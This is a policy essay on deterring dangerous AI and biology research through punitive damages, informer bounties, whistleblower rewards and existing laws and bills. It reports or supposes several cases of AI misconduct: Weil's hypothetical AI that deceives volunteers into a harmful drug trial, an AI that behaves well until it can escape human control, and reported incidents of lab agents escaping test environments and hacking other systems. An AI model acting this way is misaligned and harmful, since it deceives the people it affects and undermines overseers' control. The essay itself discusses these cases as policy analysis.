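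In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the AI's developer wanted it to deceive anybody. Weil would have the court award the victims compensation and then charge for the risk that a similar system might have done something far worse.

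The sum depends on how many near misses come before each catastrophe. If H is the harm of the catastrophe and n is the average number of near misses, then

punitive damages for each near miss = H ÷ n

Spreading the cost of a catastrophe as expensive as COVID-19 was to the United States over a thousand near misses would make the damages 16 billion dollars each, which a large developer or its insurers might be able to pay. With only ten near misses, the damages would be 1.6 trillion dollars each, and bankruptcy would again protect the company from most of them. At 10 million dollars a life, extinction would cost 82 quadrillion dollars, or 82 trillion for each of a thousand near misses, which no developer or insurer could pay.

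Some of the most dangerous systems might give no warning. Weil points out that an AI system that understood its situation could behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. The method would also miss a virus that caused a pandemic the first time it left the laboratory.

American courts don't award such damages now either. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, courts require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing such damages on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. Legislation could also require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, so that a developer couldn't start training until it found a policy it could afford.

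A reader of the summary worried about AI that produces few small incidents before a large one. The reply agrees, and adds that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that cost them money without making a catastrophe much less likely. It suggests charging most for accidents whose prevention would also have made the catastrophe less likely. Courts would then have to judge how closely an incident such as a deceitful drug trial resembles the catastrophe.

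Like Hanson's foom liability, Weil's damages apply only after research has hurt someone. They burden harmless projects less than a fine on training would, but they are much less useful against a first accident that wipes out humanity. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring developers to get official approval in advance, as drug companies must for new medicines.

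## Paying informers out of the fine

The company with 4 billion dollars in assets would train its forbidden model unless the chance of having to pay the fine exceeded 75 per cent. Few regulators catch offenders that reliably. But a laboratory can hide its plans from inspectors more easily than from its own staff, and Hanson's fine-insured bounty would give the staff a reason to report them.

### From offence to bounty

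The state sets a fine and a bounty for each offence. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, Hanson explains that the fine guides how hard insurers and their clients work to prevent offences, while the bounty guides how hard hunters work to catch them.

Suppose that training a model above a certain size carries a fine of 50 million dollars and a bounty of 10 million. A case might go like this:

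1. A technician at a data centre notices that a customer's training run is over the limit.
2. The technician sells the computer logs to a firm of bounty hunters for 1 million dollars.
3. The firm spends 3 million on experts and lawyers and takes the customer to court.
4. The court convicts, and the customer's insurer pays the state 50 million.
5. The state pays the firm 10 million, which leaves the firm a profit of 6 million.

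The state keeps the other 40 million and can use some of it to compensate victims, if there are any.

In Hanson's slides, *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, only the first hunter to convince a court gets the bounty. If several hunters are ready to sue at once, the state could auction the right to go first. *Expand Bounty Hunting*, an earlier post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, proposes using a betting market instead and giving the case to the firm with the best odds of winning. The post also proposes raising the bounty gradually, so that the state pays little for easy cases and more for hard ones.

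Hanson is unsure how far hunters should be able to invade people's privacy. This matters because most of the evidence against an AI developer would be on the developer's own computers, and without a right to search them, hunters would depend on insiders.

Hanson argues in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* that the fine should be larger than the bounty. New hunters keep entering until their average costs are close to the bounty, and those costs are part of the harm an offence does to society. A fine that also covers the direct harm must therefore exceed the bounty. If the cost of hunting made up most of the harm, it might be better to legalise the act, but that is hardly a concern for an experiment that could start a pandemic.

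### The chance that somebody talks

If n people know about an offence and each informs with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that one person keeps quiet is 1 − p, so the chance that all n people do is (1 − p)ⁿ. (The 2025 LessWrong post on fining AI research misprints this formula.) The table shows how quickly the risk that someone informs grows with the size of the group.

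| People who know | Each informs with 1% chance | Each informs with 3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 60% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |
| 500 | 99% | over 99.9% |

This arithmetic is why Extinction Bounties calls large forbidden projects "virtually doomed to fail".

Informing doesn't guarantee a conviction. If courts convict in 80 per cent of leaked cases and 100 people each have a 3 per cent chance of informing, the company has a 76 per cent chance of having to pay the fine, which is just enough to deter it. If each person's chance of informing is 1 per cent, the company's risk is 51 per cent, which would deter it only if the state could also seize the profit from the model.

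The chance of a leak depends on how many people could prove the offence. A company with 500 engineers might let only ten of them see that a training run is over the legal limit. The other 490 would have no evidence to report, and the chance of a leak would be 10 or 26 per cent instead of nearly 100.

The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues often have the same reasons to stay silent. They may own shares in the company or believe that its work will cure diseases. Suppose that in four projects out of five nobody would ever inform, while in the fifth each person has a 5 per cent chance of informing. The average chance per person is still 1 per cent, but the chance of a leak from a group of 100 is only 20 per cent, not the 63 per cent that the formula gives. Hiring more people barely raises this chance, because the four loyal projects would not leak at any size.

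Fear can also make colleagues' choices depend on one another. Since the state pays only the first informer, an engineer who suspects that a colleague is about to inform has a reason to do so first. A rumour could then make several people rush to report. A very large bounty might also tempt otherwise loyal people, particularly if the state pays it for each offender.

### Hush money

Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* illustrates a weakness in the scheme with a fine of 50 million dollars and a bounty of 10 million. A hunter who finds the secret laboratory can collect the bounty in court, but the laboratory might offer 15 million for silence. The hunter would then be 5 million better off, the laboratory would save 35 million, and the training would continue.

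Hanson lists several obstacles to such a deal. The laboratory can't be sure that another hunter won't find the same evidence, or buy it from the hunter the laboratory has just paid. The hunter may be bluffing and recording the conversation to get proof of guilt. A hunter who has been paid once can also come back for more, so the laboratory would want to spread the payments over time. For these reasons Hanson expects hunters to get much less than the full fine.

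But if the fine is more than about three times the bounty, Hanson thinks the state would have to ban these deals, along with most contact between hunters and insurers. He admits this ban might be hard to enforce.

Making the bounty as large as the fine would reduce the temptation to settle privately, but not remove it. Suppose both are 50 million dollars, the bounty hunter has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side 3 million. On average, the trial would gain the hunter 27 million and cost the laboratory 33 million, so both would prefer a settlement of any amount between those figures. If the bounty were only 10 million and the fine stayed the same, the trial would be worth 3 million to the hunter, and both sides would prefer any settlement between 3 million and 33 million.

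Buying witnesses' silence also costs more when several people can prove the offence. At 15 million dollars each, paying off four of them would cost more than the fine.

Hanson is fairly unconcerned about blackmail by amateurs who come across evidence in everyday life, because they spend little on the search and so add little to the total harm of the crime. This reasoning makes sense for ordinary crime but fits dangerous research poorly. The amateur who finds a secret AI project is likely to be one of its engineers, and an engineer who accepts hush money lets the company finish the model.

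The bounty can't safely be larger than the fine. If an offence carried a fine of 1 million dollars and a bounty of 2 million, two friends could arrange for one to commit it and the other to report it, and share the difference. The same scheme could work if the offender can't pay the whole fine and the state makes up the rest of the bounty from taxes.

### False accusations and late reports

Bounty hunters earn nothing unless they win, which should discourage careless accusations but does less to prevent forgery. If a set of fake computer logs has a 10 per cent chance of fooling a court, a bounty of 10 million dollars gives the logs an expected value of 1 million dollars to the forger.

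Hanson's reply in the slides is to "keep courts skeptical". Yet *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* suggests that competition between hunters might let courts do without juries and convict on weaker evidence, because people would have less reason to fear collusion between the state's prosecutors and its judges. That would be a mistake when a fine can bankrupt a laboratory. A larger bounty gives people more reason to invent evidence, so courts should demand stronger proof and penalize forgers heavily.

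A hunter who learns that a laboratory is about to start a forbidden experiment may also let it happen, because there is no bounty to claim until the experiment begins. Hanson would like the hunter to sell the warning to the laboratory's insurer, who could step in. But a hunter who can discuss future crimes with an insurer can also use the meeting to negotiate silence about a past crime. Where the fine is much larger than the bounty, Hanson would leave prevention to insurers rather than hunters.

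This is a serious concession if the experiment might release a new virus. A bounty that rises with time makes the problem worse, because a hunter who is sure nobody else has the evidence can withhold it until the bounty grows. A legislature could reduce the problem by making it an offence to prepare for the research, for example by reserving the computers for a forbidden training run. Hunters could then collect the bounty before the dangerous work began.

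### Offenders who report themselves

Extinction Bounties tells a story about a drug dealer who learns that the police will pay 100,000 dollars for each offender convicted. The dealer and two runners hand over all their records, including the evidence against themselves. They get their own fines back as bounties, and nobody else can claim a reward for reporting them. The evidence leads to 17 other convictions, which bring in 1.7 million dollars in bounties, and the dealer keeps 800,000 of it.

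Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* applies the idea to banned AI experiments. A researcher who suspects that bounty hunters are about to catch him could confess first. Someone else might join the project intending to expose it. No company in the field would want to hire either of them afterwards, because insurers would charge so much to cover them.

Hanson would reduce the fine for offenders who turn themselves in quickly, but would pay them no bounty. Their fine could be lower because it would no longer need to make up for the offenders who escape. If an offence does 3 million dollars of harm and offenders have a 30 per cent chance of conviction, the normal fine is 10 million, leaving out the cost of enforcement. Somebody who confesses would pay about 3 million. An offender who keeps quiet also loses 3 million on average, so confessing is worthwhile only for those who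 think their own chance of conviction has risen above 30 per cent.

The version in *Extinction Bounties* is better at breaking up a group, because the first member to confess profits even if nobody was about to catch them. It is also easier to abuse. An entrepreneur could set up a forbidden laboratory, hire 50 people, report them all and collect a million dollars for each. The US False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the government, deals with this by letting courts cut the reward of anyone who planned the fraud and by denying it to anyone convicted of taking part.

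A laboratory also can't recover its whole fine by reporting itself unless the bounty is as large as the fine. With a fine of 50 million and a bounty of 10 million, it would still lose 40 million.

A reasonable compromise would be to pay people nothing for reporting themselves but a full bounty for each accomplice they report, unless they organised the project. Hanson might well agree, since he answers "That's good" in his slides to the worry that criminals would make the best bounty hunters.

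### Too much enforcement or too little

In *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975), William Landes and Richard Posner responded to Becker and Stigler's idea of paying enforcers out of fines. They argued that such enforcers would pursue too many offenders. A higher fine should let a government catch fewer offenders and still deter crime, but if enforcers keep the fine, raising it attracts more enforcers.

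Suppose a factory does 1,000 dollars of damage by dumping waste. The government sets a fine of 20,000 dollars and intends to catch one offender in 20, so that the expected penalty equals the damage. But private investigators, who receive the 20,000-dollar fine in each case, catch half the offenders. The expected penalty rises to 10,000 dollars, and factories spend thousands of dollars to prevent 1,000 dollars of damage.

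Hanson's separate bounty can correct this excessive enforcement. The government could keep the fine at 20,000 dollars and pay investigators just enough to catch one offender in 20. But a bounty smaller than the fine encourages bribery, because an offender can pay an investigator more than the bounty to keep quiet and still save money.

In *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (1980), A. Mitchell Polinsky pointed out the opposite danger, that private enforcers may do too little. They have to cover their costs from the fines, whereas a government can spend more than it collects if the deterrence is worth the money.

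Deterring offenders can make the shortage worse, because hunters are paid only for convictions. If they spend 100 million dollars a year watching laboratories and earn 10 million for each conviction, they need ten convictions a year to break even. Once the fine has deterred all but two offenders, some hunters will go out of business, and laboratories will have less to fear.

For dangerous research, too little enforcement is probably a greater risk than too much. People who want no frontier training won't mind if the expected penalty exceeds the harm, although honest laboratories would still have to tolerate bounty hunters prying into their work. Insiders reduce the risk of too little enforcement because they already have the evidence and don't have to recover the cost of a search. A government that relied on them would still be wise to keep some salaried inspectors through years when there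 is nothing to report.

### How well rewards have worked

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays informers 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected when penalties exceed 1 million dollars. Between 2011 and September 2024 it awarded more than 2.2 billion dollars to 444 people. The largest award, 279 million dollars, came in May 2023. Extinction Bounties links it to a bribery case that the telecoms company Ericsson settled in 2019 for about 1.06 billion dollars.

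The False Claims Act is closer to Hanson's scheme, because an informer can sue on the government's behalf and continue the case even if the government declines to join. Successful informers usually receive 15 to 30 per cent of the proceeds. In the year to September 2025, settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded 6.8 billion dollars and informers filed 1,297 new cases, both of which were records.

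One of the largest rewards went to Michael Bawduniak, a former employee of the drug company Biogen. Extinction Bounties reports that he spent seven years documenting secret payments to doctors who prescribed the company's drugs. Biogen settled for $900 million in 2022, and Bawduniak received about $266 million. The case is good evidence that a large reward can make years of work worthwhile. But a developer can train an AI model in a few months, so an informer who took seven years would be far too late.

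Extinction Bounties treats the SEC's payments to informers as proof that even the best-hidden conspiracies "reliably spring leaks". The payments can't prove that, because nobody knows how many conspiracies have stayed hidden. Some of the informers might also have come forward without a reward.

A comparison between industries is more useful. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where the government is a major customer and rewards under the False Claims Act are often available. In industries without such rewards, they exposed 14 per cent. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

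*The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a few studies that found the SEC's programme reduced false accounting and deterred insider trading, but it calls these results tentative. It adds that in 2021 three-quarters of the SEC's informers had first raised the matter inside their company, which suggests that the prospect of a reward did not stop them from giving their employer a chance to fix the problem.

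Hanson draws on a different kind of bounty hunter. In the United States, private companies guarantee that defendants will turn up for trial and send hunters after those who don't. *Expand Bounty Hunting* quotes a New York Times report that these companies' clients are more likely to appear in court and, if they flee, more likely to be caught. According to the report, this may be because the companies choose reliable clients. Their hunters also know exactly whom they are looking for, unlike someone trying to discover a secret laboratory.

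Rewards have sometimes turned the public against informers. England's Gin Act of 1736 required anyone who sold gin in small quantities to buy a licence for 50 pounds a year, which hardly any seller could afford. It promised informers a share of the fines. Many street sellers were too poor to pay the fines, so in 1737 Parliament had the excise office give informers 5 pounds even when it couldn't collect. Informers brought thousands of cases. Crowds beat them in the streets and killed some. Parliament made such attacks a serious crime in 1738, but enforcement of the Gin Act soon faded, and Parliament repealed it in 1743.

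Engineers who inform on AI research are unlikely to be attacked by a mob, but they may lose their friends and careers, and a reward has to make up for that. Bounties for reporting gin sellers met hostility because the sellers' neighbours saw nothing wrong with selling gin. A bounty for reporting AI research would face similar hostility if most people in the industry thought the research was harmless. The public would probably support a bounty for reporting work that makes viruses more contagious.

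### Rewards for reporting smuggled AI chips

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act is the closest the United States has come to a bounty of this kind for AI, though it concerns exports rather than research. American law restricts sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the restrictions. IAPS estimates that smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of these chips into China.

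Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, people who provide original information that leads to a fine could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the amount the government collects. Foreigners would qualify as well as Americans, which matters because most of the offences happen abroad. People on certain U.S. sanctions and export blacklists would not qualify, and neither would federal employees who find the information while doing their jobs.

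The bill deals with several of the problems in Hanson's scheme:

- **False reports:** Informers must swear to their information under penalty of perjury to receive an award. The department can stop taking reports from people who have repeatedly sent in ones that weren't credible.
- **Delay:** The department accepts reports about chips that smugglers are about to export, and it can pay awards for attempted offences. It also considers how promptly an informer came forward when it sets the award.
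- **Retaliation:** An employee who loses a job for informing can get it back, with double the lost pay and legal costs.

Compliance officers and auditors can't normally claim an award for what they learn at work. They can if at least 120 days have passed since they told the company's senior staff, or if they had good reason to think that the company was obstructing an investigation or that reporting was necessary to prevent serious financial harm.

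Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), officials would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open an investigation. The text as first introduced also required them to finish most investigations within 180 days and to update informers every 30 days. The later version allows a "reasonable amount of time" for investigations and requires updates every 90 days. Unlike Hanson's hunters, informers couldn't take a case to court themselves if officials were slow or uninterested.

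Rewards under the bill could be very large. Front companies obtained more than 2.9 million pieces of AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for the Chinese company Huawei. The offence came to light only because an independent firm took a Huawei chip apart. IAPS calculates that if TSMC were fined $1 billion, the people who discovered the offence could have earned $300 million.

Informers would earn less in most years. The bureau's median annual penalty total since 2011 is 29 million dollars, so awards of 10 to 30 per cent would give all informers together about 3 million to 9 million a year. Better tips should lead to more fines, but many smugglers work through small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. These resellers may have no American assets and too little money to pay. An informer who exposes one may get nothing, because the award is a share of what the government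 collects.

Paying informers only out of collected fines makes it hard to profit from staged offences, as IAPS points out, but it doesn't prevent bribery. With awards of 10 to 30 per cent, the fine is between about 3.3 and 10 times the bounty, above the level at which Hanson would ban private deals. A smuggler facing a fine of 100 million dollars could offer an informer 40 million, which is more than the largest possible award of 30 million. The SEC's programme has the same gap between fine and award and still attracts many informers, so perhaps the obstacles to hush money are as strong as Hanson thinks, though successful bribes wouldn't appear in the programme's statistics.

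The bill has had little open opposition. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version 43 to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its version on 20 May without a recorded vote. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* shows that the House received it the next day and held it "at the desk", which means no committee had to consider it before a vote.

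In June its House sponsor, Tom Kean, tried to attach a version to a larger bill, apparently the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would guarantee an award when the fine exceeds 1 million dollars, whereas the Senate's version only permits one. It would also forbid employers to stop people from contacting the department, which might make it a little harder to pay people to stay silent.

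A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes three chip measures in the bill, covering Congress's power over exports, the tracking of chips and sales of chipmaking equipment. The article doesn't mention rewards for informers, so the separate bill on those rewards still seems to be waiting for a vote in the House. The article may have left out such a provision, though, because the defence bill is more than 4,000 pages long. If the separate bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

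## What national law can fine today

A bounty hunter can't earn anything by reporting legal research. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws on frontier AI, but none bans training a more powerful model. Their fines mostly punish developers for hiding risks or for breaking safety rules on products they sell. Some biology laws do make certain experiments a crime. Under one such law, Michigan can fine a single scientist ten times as much as California can fine an AI company for one violation.

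### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the provider of such a model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or 15 million euros if that is more. The provider must have done one of these things intentionally or negligently:

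- broken the Act's rules on general-purpose models
- withheld information that the Commission requested, or given misleading answers
- failed to take a measure the Commission requested, such as reducing a risk
- refused to let the Commission examine the model.

The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. A company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, but the court can increase the fine as well as reduce it.

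The fines apply more clearly to products than to research. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*, a company is a provider only if it places a model on the market. A company that trained a model and used it only for its own experiments would probably not count. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development on any model before it goes on sale.

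The Commission may soon have to decide how far this exemption goes. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such tests.

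The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase to mean planned trials outside the laboratory. Nobody planned these escapes, so they don't count as such testing, even when an agent breaks into another company's computers. The Commission has a better argument in its 2025 guidelines, which treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. The safety duties for a model that a company intends to sell could then apply while the company is still developing it. If the lawyers are right instead, the Commission could punish a laboratory accident only indirectly, for example by fining a company that gave misleading answers about it.

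### Three American states

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The law therefore covers work inside the laboratory, but it penalizes developers only for failing to disclose dangerous work.

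*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) limits the penalty to $1 million per violation. A company can be fined for missing documents, false statements, unreported safety incidents or violations of its own plan.

The last of these comes closest to a fine on research. If a company's plan said it would stop training a model that learned to make bioweapons, continuing to train it would be a violation. However, the company writes the plan, and the risk of a fine gives it a reason to promise less. It can also change the plan later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

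The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones have some of the same duties. A company that only does research has no revenue, so the clause would not apply to it even if it raised 5 billion dollars from investors and spent it all on training. This makes the clause less useful for deterring dangerous research.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, punishes much the same failures. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets a maximum fine of 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for each later one. The maximums were originally 10 million and 30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that the governor pushed for lower penalties, and called the remaining stakes "modest". New York cut its maximum fines by 90 percent before any could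 be imposed, whereas Premise 6 assumes that a state can keep raising its fines until research slows.

The insurance publisher IRMI notes that the RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI models. Few universities could afford to train a frontier model, but a rich donor or company might pay for it. A law that fines dangerous research could not safely include this exemption, because a model is equally dangerous whether a university or a company trains it.

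Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its maximum fines match New York's, and from 2028 they will also apply to large developers that fail to get an independent audit.

One clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* penalizes development itself. From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. Not filing carries a penalty of $1,000 a day. But the statement only has to list details such as the company's addresses, main owners and contact people, so any developer that files it and pays the fee can go ahead.

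In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. Hanson's bounty hunters could not sue for them, and employees who report a violation would get no share of the fine. Illinois does protect some employees from retaliation and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report problems internally.

### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a federal testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would apply to anyone who takes steps to start a training run, whatever their revenue, so it would close the start-up gap. Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and finished models on request. A developer that refused would owe at least 1 million dollars a day. Unlike the other American laws and bills discussed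 here, the bill sets no maximum fine.

Developers that cooperate could still keep training under the bill. But it would direct the Energy Department to recommend permanent rules within 360 days, possibly including licences, so it might lead to real limits later. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025, and it was referred to a committee the same day. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no later action.

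Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft has similar duties to the state laws and a maximum fine of 1 million dollars per violation, but counts each day as a separate violation.

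The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that these penalties may be weaker than the states', because New York and Illinois can fine companies 3 million dollars for repeat violations. That is true if a company breaks several rules in a single day, but the draft would probably be much harsher for one long violation. A company that failed to publish its safety plan for 100 days could owe 100 million dollars under the draft, but perhaps only 1 million in California.

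The draft would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. A federal law could therefore add new fines but also remove some state ones.

In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. It appears to be among the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee by 17 September, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor.

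Another bill would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports maximum penalties of $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for defying an order to shut a model down. The government could issue that order in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill days after OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. Depending on how officials write the rules, the bill could cover models that their developers never released.

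Anthropic has drafted its own bill and circulated it in Congress. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the government could block a model's release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing a billion dollars of damage. Outside evaluators would periodically examine the developer and its models. Blocking a dangerous model's release can cost the company far more than a fine, because the company loses much of the profit from the model. But the company would already have done the research, and someone could still steal the model or use it inside the company.

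A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the state dissolves the company. The sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September (Maura Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

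Dissolving a company may be a milder penalty than a fine that takes everything it has. When a company dissolves, its owners normally share whatever is left after it has paid its debts. Unless the state confiscated the assets, the shareholders could sell the computers, keep the money and invest in a new laboratory abroad.

Prison would be a stronger deterrent. The idealistic engineer described earlier gained the equivalent of 700,000 dollars a year by staying at the laboratory and would pay 500,000 dollars to avoid each year in prison. If every year mattered equally, a 20-year sentence would be as bad as a fine of 10 million dollars, and a 7 per cent chance of conviction would be enough to deter the engineer. But people probably worry less about the twentieth year than the first, so the chance might have to be higher.

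None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January will lapse.

### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 17 billion dollars, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about 185 million dollars a day. The table shows how long the company took to bring in enough money to pay each fine.

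| Law or proposal | Offence | Fine in dollars | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Hiding risks or breaking own safety plan | Up to 1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York and Illinois | Much the same, repeated | Up to 3 million | 23 minutes |
| Illinois filing rule | Developing a model without filing | 1,000 a day | Half a second a day |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Refusing federal tests | At least 1 million a day | At least 8 minutes a day |
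| Great American AI Act draft | Hiding risks | Up to 1 million a day | 8 minutes a day |
| Kill-switch bill | Defying a shutdown order | Up to 20 million a day | 2.6 hours a day |

Anthropic can afford less than one would expect from its revenue, because it had an operating loss of 567 million dollars in the same quarter. Still, investors who accept a loss that large are unlikely to notice another million dollars.

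A small fine can deter a small offence. A company saves very little by not publishing a document, so even a 30 per cent chance of paying 1 million dollars may persuade it to publish. It has a much stronger incentive to withhold a document that would delay a valuable product. Suppose a new model would bring in 20 million dollars a day, and reporting a safety incident would postpone its release by a week. Hiding the incident is then worth up to 140 million dollars, and a 1-million-dollar fine won't deter the company even if the state always catches it.

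The EU's fine grows with the company, but it is based on the previous year's turnover. If turnover multiplies by g in a year, the maximum fine as a share of current turnover is

3% ÷ g

The maximum fine is 2.7 per cent of current turnover for a company growing by 10 per cent a year, and 1.5 per cent for one whose turnover doubles in a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose about twelvefold from 2025 to 2026, from 1.4 billion dollars to 17 billion. At that rate of growth, the maximum is 0.25 per cent.

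If Anthropic's revenue had been 1.4 billion dollars in every quarter of 2025, its turnover for the year would have been 5.6 billion. The largest EU fine in December 2026 would then be 168 million dollars, less than one day's revenue. If the Commission waited until January 2027, it could probably use the turnover for 2026. Fortune's growth figures imply about 33 billion dollars for the first three quarters of that year, so the year's total might be around 50 billion and the maximum fine 1.5 billion, about nine times as large.

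Even the larger sum may be too small to deter a company. Deterring the one in the earlier example took a fine of more than 10 billion dollars, which the EU's rule allows only for companies with a turnover above 333 billion dollars. The largest technology companies may have a turnover that high, but most developers do not.

A laboratory with no sales would face the fixed maximum of 15 million euros. If it had raised 5 billion euros from investors, the fine would be 0.3 per cent of the amount raised.

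### How the law punishes biologists

The US government keeps a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, and requires laboratories that hold them to register. In 2002 Congress set civil penalties for each violation of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, and these limits have since risen with inflation. Some violations can also lead to prison.

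Texas A&M University paid one of the best-known penalties. In 2006 a laboratory worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, and tests showed that others had been exposed to Q fever. The university failed to report the infection or the exposures to the federal government. A watchdog group discovered them through public records requests, and in 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended all of the university's work with the listed pathogens. In 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

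That is a small sum for a university with a research budget of hundreds of millions of dollars. The suspension probably hurt more, because it stopped the work at once. As with the American AI laws, the main problem was the failure to report accidents. The experiments could have been legal if the university had followed the rules.

A government that funds research can also punish a laboratory by withdrawing the money. In January 2025, the US health department barred EcoHealth Alliance, which had passed federal money to a virology institute in Wuhan, from federal funding for five years. Under a presidential order issued in May 2025, institutions that broke new rules on dangerous biological research could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. A laboratory that receives $10 million a year in these grants could lose $50 million over that period.

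Cutting off state funding avoids the judgment-proof problem because the state withholds money instead of having to collect it. It is useless against a company funded by private investment, so it would do far more to slow pathogen research than frontier AI.

Michigan's 1998 law on human cloning comes much closer to the fines that Extinction Bounties proposes. Anyone who clones a human embryo can be fined up to $10 million, imprisoned for up to ten years, or both. The penalties apply even if the experiment harms no one, and the fine is large enough to bankrupt nearly any scientist. But the law is poor evidence that such fines work. There might have been no cloning in Michigan even without it, because cloning a person is difficult, few scientists want to do it, and most people find the idea repellent.

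In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, a forbidden kind of experiment. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about 430,000 dollars. Two colleagues received smaller fines and shorter sentences.

The fine came too late to prevent the experiment, and He returned to gene-editing research after his release in 2022. The court convicted him of practising medicine illegally because Chinese criminal law had no specific offence of implanting an edited embryo until the legislature created one in 2020. The older offence applied because his experiment involved patients. Prosecutors would have more trouble finding an existing offence that covers training an AI model on rented computers.

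### Where the offence begins

A new offence needs a definition. Extinction Bounties would leave the boundary for more powerful models "a little fuzzy", but it would still allow products built on existing models, including systems in which several AI agents work together.

The first problem is that the word "powerful" is unclear. A new model might be better than earlier ones at mathematics but worse at chemistry. A developer might improve an existing model by training it further, or make a small model that matches last year's largest one. These are ordinary projects at AI companies, and an engineer who could lose everything would need to know in advance which were illegal.

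American courts can strike down a law that is too vague, because it gives people no fair chance to obey it and lets officials choose whom to punish. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court rejected an Oklahoma law that made state contractors pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Each day of underpayment was a separate offence, but a contractor couldn't tell which wage was current or where the locality ended.

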